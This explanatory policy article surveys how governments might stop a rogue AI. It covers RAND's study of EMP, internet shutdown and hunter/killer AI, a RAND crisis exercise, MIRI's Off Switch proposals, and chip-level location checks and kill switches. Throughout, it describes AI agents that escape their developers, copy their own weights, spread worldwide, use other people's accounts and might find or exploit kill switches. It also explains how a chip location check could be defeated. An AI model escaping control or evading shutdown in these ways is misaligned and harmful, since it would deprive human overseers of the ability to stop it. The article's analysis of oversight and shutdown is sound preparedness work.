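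Removing open models would also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on one to investigate the July attack. A government that managed to disable every open model during a cyberattack might slow the victims more than the attacker.

Hardware limits how many copies of a large model can run. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025. At 16 H100s per copy, that is enough to run almost a million copies of a one-terabyte model. The five American companies that own about 71% of this computing power could search their machines for a forbidden model, but the remaining chips could still run about 285,000 copies, and smaller models need far less hardware.

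### Three ways to fight an AI that has spread worldwide

A model might also spread without anyone publishing it, by copying its own weights to other computers. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it would then no longer depend on machines that its developer could switch off.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three extreme responses to that situation. He assumes that the AI threatens humanity or the survival of the US government and can keep running without people to maintain it. He considers only measures that the United States might carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. He therefore leaves out cutting power to a particular data center, though he thinks it would probably be part of any wider response.

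**Electromagnetic pulse.** The United States would explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to create pulses that damage electronics below. At its strongest, such a pulse reaches 50,000 volts per meter, enough to induce 500 volts in a piece of metal one centimeter long and destroy many small components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse tenfold, and Vermeer thinks the way large data centers are built may protect the computers inside. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

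The number of weapons is also a problem. Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering just a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 150 \text{ million km}^2}{100{,}000 \text{ km}^2} = 150$$

The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. They might cripple the electricity grid while leaving the AI's best-protected machines intact. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this approach may not be viable, and that cutting a region's power would probably be better if officials knew where the AI was running.

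**Shutting down the internet.** This would stop copies of the AI from spreading further or coordinating with one another, but each copy could continue on its own machine. Vermeer considers three methods:

- The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop telling other networks how to reach them. This might make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and almost all would have to act together.
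- The organizations that run the internet's central address directory could switch it off. Twelve organizations run it, nine of them American, so Vermeer thinks this might be the most practical method. Most address lookups would fail after about a day, because many computers keep temporary copies. An AI that had stored the numerical addresses it needed might not notice.
- Workers could physically disconnect the cables and the buildings where networks meet. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest of these buildings and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 such buildings and 600 cables, as well as satellites and private links, so a complete shutdown on any useful timescale would be impossible.

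None of the three methods would remove the AI, and all would do great harm because banks, emergency services and utilities rely on the internet. They would also cut off the people fighting the AI. A cloud company's engineers could no longer suspend an account on another continent, so somebody would have to visit each data center, and officials would have trouble telling that person which machines to stop. Vermeer thinks the first two methods might be feasible for a short time and the third is infeasible.

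**Using AI against AI.** One option is a program that copies itself onto the computers a rogue AI is using and fills them with useless calculations, so that the AI has no computing power left. RAND researcher Edward Geist calls such programs "digital vermin". Another option is a "hunter/killer" AI that would break into those computers and delete the rogue AI. Its big advantage would be computing power, because its owners could give it entire data centers while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used.

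Both versions would do less damage to physical infrastructure than a nuclear pulse, but they could create a second emergency, because a program that spreads by itself and takes over computers is similar to the rogue AI it is meant to fight. Vermeer would ideally give digital vermin a kill switch, but he considers it optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Restrictions that keep a hunter/killer AI under human control might make it too weak to win. He thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative.

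Vermeer suggests that a government could combine the options, starting with AI tools, then restricting the internet, and using an electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. Even this might fail, and he concludes that preventing such a crisis matters most. An escaped AI that needed human maintenance, or that ran at only a few dozen known sites, would be much easier to fight with ordinary shutdowns. But those shutdowns would require help from other countries, so Vermeer wants governments to plan together before a crisis.

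### RAND's exercise with a rogue AI

Vermeer assumes that officials know they are fighting an AI, but participants in the RAND exercise *Infinite Potential* first had to decide who was attacking them.

Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months in 2025, with 50 participants altogether. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to agree on advice for the president.

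The first turn began with a huge cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

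During the first turn, participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favored | Relationship with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | A forceful response to an act of war, including steps to deter or preempt action around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Locking down networks quickly, together with other countries | Essential partner |

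The United States could not prepare for war with China and ask for its help at the same time. If officials wrongly blamed China, they might start a war and lose the partner they most needed to contain the AI. They might also wrongly blame an AI and share sensitive information with the country that was attacking them. Waiting for better evidence would be dangerous too, because the agents were spreading. In the story, the attacker's identity became clear after a week, somewhat sooner than in the real investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

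Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A shutdown power would be valuable here because officials could use it before they knew who had programmed the machines or why. They would still need to know which machines were affected.

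In all four sessions, participants doubted that the government could carry out such shutdowns well. They wanted to switch off particular robots, vehicles or control systems without stopping all of them, and they lacked a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure. They also expected to depend on the equipment's manufacturers, some of them foreign. A few suggested building physical switches into the machines in case an attacker had taken over the software. Two groups discussed how such switches might threaten security or civil rights, since whoever controlled them could disable a great deal of private property.

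Participants also asked for:

- experts who could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI model and trace its origin, perhaps through a partnership with AI companies;
- secure communications and backup systems for essential services;
- a private channel to the Chinese government, set up before any crisis;
- weapons against the rogue AI, from isolating one infected data center to electromagnetic pulses.

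Vermeer, who also helped write the exercise report, published his study of extreme options the following month. It suggests that the last request on that list is unlikely to be met. In every session, some participants also wanted to keep developing AI during the crisis because they expected to need it for defense. That request could conflict with a broad shutdown.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of what would work. RAND's researchers chose a scenario involving loss of control, and a two-hour discussion can't test whether a shutdown would have stopped the agents. Most participants were analysts rather than officials, and the researchers changed the scenario slightly between sessions. Still, groups with quite different experience were ready to order drastic measures within a week, but nobody had given them a plan that identified what to switch off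 or whom to call.

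## Proposals to build an off-switch in advance

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argue that governments should build the means to halt AI before they face an emergency like the one in RAND's exercise. MIRI worked mainly on the technical problem of making AI safe until 2023, when it began to shift towards policy. Its governance researchers believe that AI development on its present course is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction.

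In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure to shut down sufficiently dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. It would have to stop urgent threats quickly, such as an AI that has escaped from its developer. It would also have to keep frontier AI development halted for as long as researchers need to make it safe, which could be decades. Barnett and Scher think emergency measures alone would fail, because developers would go back to building systems that nobody knows how to control.

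They expect a pause of months or years between the emergency and the long moratorium. If American developers had a large enough lead, the United States could pause alone and use the time to negotiate. With a small lead, it would need China to pause at the same time.

Nobody has designed most of an off-switch yet. Most of Barnett and Scher's work is a list of about 400 research questions, such as who would give the order to use it and how many false alarms to accept. They also ask whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow. Judging by the emergency statutes, a president could try, but only by stretching laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

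### What is ready and what is missing

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded the readiness of technology that a halt might need. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means there is no working prototype. The table shows some of their grades.

| Task | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Track shipments, inspect data centers | Move AI chips into declared data centers | Chips that report their own location |
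| Control the chips | Kill switches and other controls in the data center | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Controls built into the chip, monitoring software |
| Limit the spread of models | Restrict the release of weights | Protect weights from theft | Models that run only on particular hardware |

Most of the measures with high grades need people on site, such as inspectors who count chips or engineers who switch off a data hall. Technology that would work without trusting those people mostly gets low grades. A high grade also doesn't mean that anyone has put the measure in place. OpenAI had the technical means to shut down its research model in July but still missed a checkpoint.

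Barnett and colleagues did not grade the measures meant specifically for emergencies. They suggest that investigators might trace a rogue AI by looking for watermarks, hidden patterns that some developers put in their models' output. They also suggest slowing its spread with stricter identity checks at cloud companies, online banks and freelance job sites, where an escaped AI might rent computers or earn money. These checks would miss an AI that uses somebody else's account, as the agents in the July attack did. Their other suggestions include finding and fixing security flaws in advance, and running publicity campaigns to discourage people from cooperating with rogue AIs.

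They also describe a plan, called Last-minute Wake-up, for a world where governments do nothing substantial until AI is very advanced and has already caused serious harm. Governments would first contain the emergency, then monitor the world's AI chips, limit the computing power anyone may use for training, and ban research that would make training more efficient. If existing models are dangerous, governments may have to restrict those too.

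This plan would be less disruptive if inspectors could verify what a chip was computing, because hospitals and businesses could go on using approved models. Otherwise, governments might have to switch off the chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that they had no power. This is a good reason to develop monitoring early, even if a halt seems unlikely.

A second plan would stop the production of new AI chips. Only dozens of advanced factories make them, and rival states could easily confirm that a factory had closed. But this wouldn't affect chips already in use, so production would have to stop before there were enough chips to produce a dangerous model.

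### How governments could lose the option

In June 2026 Barnett examined what could make a later halt impossible. He considered a halt in which states ban training runs above a certain size, gather AI chips in monitored data centers and check each other's compliance. He identified four groups of developments, 15 in all, that could defeat such a halt, and judged how hard each would be to undo.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
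|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of hardware | | Existing chips scatter; chip production spreads | Owners learn to fool the monitors |
| Limits on training stop working | More efficient algorithms; new methods that need far less training | Distributed training; failure of research bans | |
| Dangerous models exist | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can survive on its own | | |
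| Politics | | Society depends on AI; power shifts between countries, or they go to war | Company lobbying; states refuse inspection; weak enforcement |

All five of the nearly irreversible developments involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. The list includes training a dangerous model, even if the developer never releases it, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Barnett's broad definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes a model that could substantially help develop a more dangerous one, or could be modified to do so.

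He accepts that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. This argument would apply equally well in any year, so a government can't use it to decide how much to spend now. It is more useful for deciding what to do first, because a government can wait longer to fix problems that are reversible.

Barnett recommends five kinds of preparation:

- Find out where AI chips are, and sell fewer of them directly to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centers instead.
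- Keep chip production concentrated by restricting exports of the machines that make chips.
- Pay for research on monitoring what chips compute, or require manufacturers to do it.
- Make developers report their models' abilities, their incidents and their chip stocks, and perhaps station inspectors with them permanently, as the United States does at nuclear power plants.
- Begin talks between the United States and China, for instance by exchanging the locations of large data centers.

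Barnett describes the present cost as relatively small. That seems right for a register of chips, but less so for restricting sales. Hugging Face used its own machines to investigate the July attack, but smaller organizations that could only rent computing power would depend more on the companies they rent from.

### How quickly training runs could shrink

A government that can find every large data center may still lose control if developers learn to train the same model with far fewer chips. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a run that needs $N_0$ chips today will need this many after $t$ years:

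$$N(t) = \frac{N_0}{r^{t}}$$

At the slow end of the range that Barnett cites, a factor of 3, a run that needs 100,000 GPUs today would need about 1,200 after four years:

$$\frac{100{,}000}{3^4} \approx 1{,}200$$

At the fast end, a factor of 60, it would need only about 28 after two years:

$$\frac{100{,}000}{60^2} \approx 28$$

The calculation assumes chips no better than today's and a run of the same length. A site with 1,200 chips would draw around 1.5 megawatts, which a utility could still notice. Twenty-eight chips would fit in four servers, far below the size at which the American rule on renting chips or the British bill on data centers applies.

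The rates are very uncertain. The factor of 3 comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only the main stage of training. The factor of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the adjustments made afterwards. The author measured a separate trend for each level of ability and got 60 by weighting the levels according to his judgment. The median of those trends was 16. For the following year he expected a factor of about 20, with an 80% chance of it being between 2 and 200.

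Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The error bars across the studies it reviews run from 1.1 to 300.

| Yearly factor | GPUs needed after two years | GPUs needed after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 6,250 |
| 3 | 11,000 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 60 | 28 | Less than 1 |

Cost figures for an older model support the slow end of the range. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that OpenAI's GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so the cost has fallen by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, partly because hardware got cheaper.

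A halt might also slow these improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the most important ones help large runs more than small ones. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a run of $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run of $3 \times 10^{16}$. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that some of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas may have come from a few old ideas that helped more as runs grew. If so, a ban on large runs would remove part of the gain and make it harder for researchers to recognize ideas that only work well at a large scale.

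This evidence is thin, because the experiments used at most $10^{18}$ operations and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times as large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also offers a plausible reply, which is that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they kept making their runs larger. If a government limited them to small runs for years, they might find methods suited to small runs instead.

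Epoch AI also credits much of the progress to better training data, including text written by stronger models. In one early example, a small model trained this way kept 97% of the stronger model's ability with 3% of the computing power. So if a halt left today's best models online, developers could still use them to make copies with less computing power.

Barnett concludes that a halt of more than a few months would probably need limits on AI research as well as on chips. Governments could regularly interview leading researchers about their work, which is feasible because fairly few people can advance frontier AI. But these interviews would seriously intrude on scientific freedom, and they would become much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

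### Switches and location checks inside the chip

Inspectors can only visit data centers they know about and are allowed to enter. Researchers have proposed building controls into the chips in the other data centers.

A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal cannot have traveled more than 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away:

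$$\frac{300{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times 0.010 \text{ s}}{2} = 1{,}500 \text{ km}$$

An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The check could therefore detect that a chip had been moved from Singapore to Beijing, but not from one building to the next. Someone who extracted the secret key could defeat the check by using another computer near the server to send the reply.

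A chip could also require a license that expires. It would stop after a fixed period unless it received a new signed license, which a government could withhold. With 30-day licenses, a dangerous workload could continue for up to 30 days after the order to stop it. Shortening the license to one hour would let a government stop the workload within an hour, but a fault at the office that issues licenses could then stop every chip just as quickly.

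Barnett proposes chips that work only if their location can be verified, using checks that owners cannot turn off. These checks would also provide an off-switch, because a chip that lost contact with the server that checks its location would eventually stop working.

None of these mechanisms is ready for an emergency. In June 2026 Barnett wrote that chip monitoring still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and would have to withstand attacks by states. The mechanisms would also be built mainly into new chips. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years, so chips with built-in controls could soon provide most of it. But the older chips could still run a great many copies of a dangerous model.

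Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, opposes built-in switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. Security engineers have made the same objection to other forms of built-in government access since the 1990s. The US government was then promoting the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials recover the key. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the officials' access. A switch in AI chips could fail more dangerously, because anyone who stole the signing key might be able to shut down banks, hospitals and cloud services in many countries at once.

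Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object. Foreign customers may not want a chip that the US government can turn off, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The security argument is sound whatever the company's motives. Barnett and Scher list as open questions how other countries could verify that the mechanisms contain no backdoor, and how to stop human hackers or a hostile AI from using the switch against other systems.

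Cloud companies already control huge numbers of chips remotely, so supporters can argue that the world accepts a similar risk. But an attacker who broke into Amazon's systems would not gain control of Microsoft's, whereas one flaw in Nvidia's chips could affect both. The objection is much weaker against a check that only reports a chip's location, or against a physical switch that somebody has to operate inside the data center. A government could install physical switches at known sites without settling the dispute over controls built into chips, which it would need mainly for sites that are hidden or abroad.

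### Who would control a global switch?

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power. Even without a switch in every chip, whoever controlled the monitored data centers could decide which companies and countries use advanced AI. Barnett and Scher themselves call centralized control of computing a major risk during a long moratorium.

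Their answer is to have many countries run the Off Switch together under the same rules. They rate the risk of a lasting authoritarian outcome as medium under this plan, the same as under today's light regulation, and as high in a race in which the US government tries to build superintelligent AI first. These ratings are their own judgments. Much of the opposition to the AI Kill Switch Act comes from people's fear of their own government, and shared control protects citizens from that less well than it protects countries from one another.

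Shared control also slows decisions. If five governments had to agree before anyone could stop an escaped AI, the damage might be done before they voted. A better arrangement would let each government order short halts on its own territory but require a joint decision for anything longer or wider.

### Rivals who do not join

A country that stops alone may fall behind. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that overly strict rules could drive AI development to places with less oversight. Leahy and Alfour, who work for ControlAI, want a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI but oppose a ban on new data centers in the United States alone. They see it as unilateral disarmament that would leave China free to continue.

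They propose agreements that take effect only when enough countries join, with inspections and penalties such as sanctions for violators. They add that countries have a right to defend themselves against a state that pursues superintelligence. Barnett also thinks military force might be necessary in extreme cases, so enforcing a halt could start the kind of war the halt was partly meant to prevent.

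Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for inspections. Under them, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Inspectors can count chips in a declared data center, as they can missiles. The comparison does not hold for model weights, which a state could copy onto a drive and hide. Barnett and Scher also accept that AI would be harder to give up than technologies countries have banned before, such as biological weapons, because it is likely to be very useful right up to the point where development has to stop.

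Competition with rivals is much less of an obstacle to an emergency halt. If a dangerous model is running in Virginia, the United States can shut it down without China's agreement, and the country would not lose its lead by pausing one run for a few weeks.

### If the danger is doubtful

Some critics think governments should not prepare for a halt at all. Winter and Bullock describe Adam Thierer's case for "permissionless innovation", under which governments would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. A Hoover Institution working paper gives more weight to resilience and to transparency at the frontier than to preventing development.

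Barnett and Scher reply that people can want an Off Switch without sharing their view of extinction, because the same tools would help against terrorism and stolen models. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also concludes that the ability to restrain AI is worth building, though its author worries about power and about ceding ground to authoritarian states. Winter and Bullock similarly recommend that governments improve their ability to regulate without yet deciding what to forbid.

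This reply works well for emergency shutdown, because someone who thinks human extinction is very unlikely could still want officials to be able to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It works less well for the moratorium, because decades of chip inspections and research limits would delay medical and scientific benefits, and would be justified only if the danger were both grave and lasting. Barnett and Scher list among their assumptions that making advanced AI safe is a hard technical problem and that defenses will often fail against attackers who use AI.

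A government that doubts those assumptions could build the emergency powers first and put off the rest. But if Barnett is right about how quickly chips spread and training gets cheaper, a long moratorium might no longer be possible by the time the government changed its mind.
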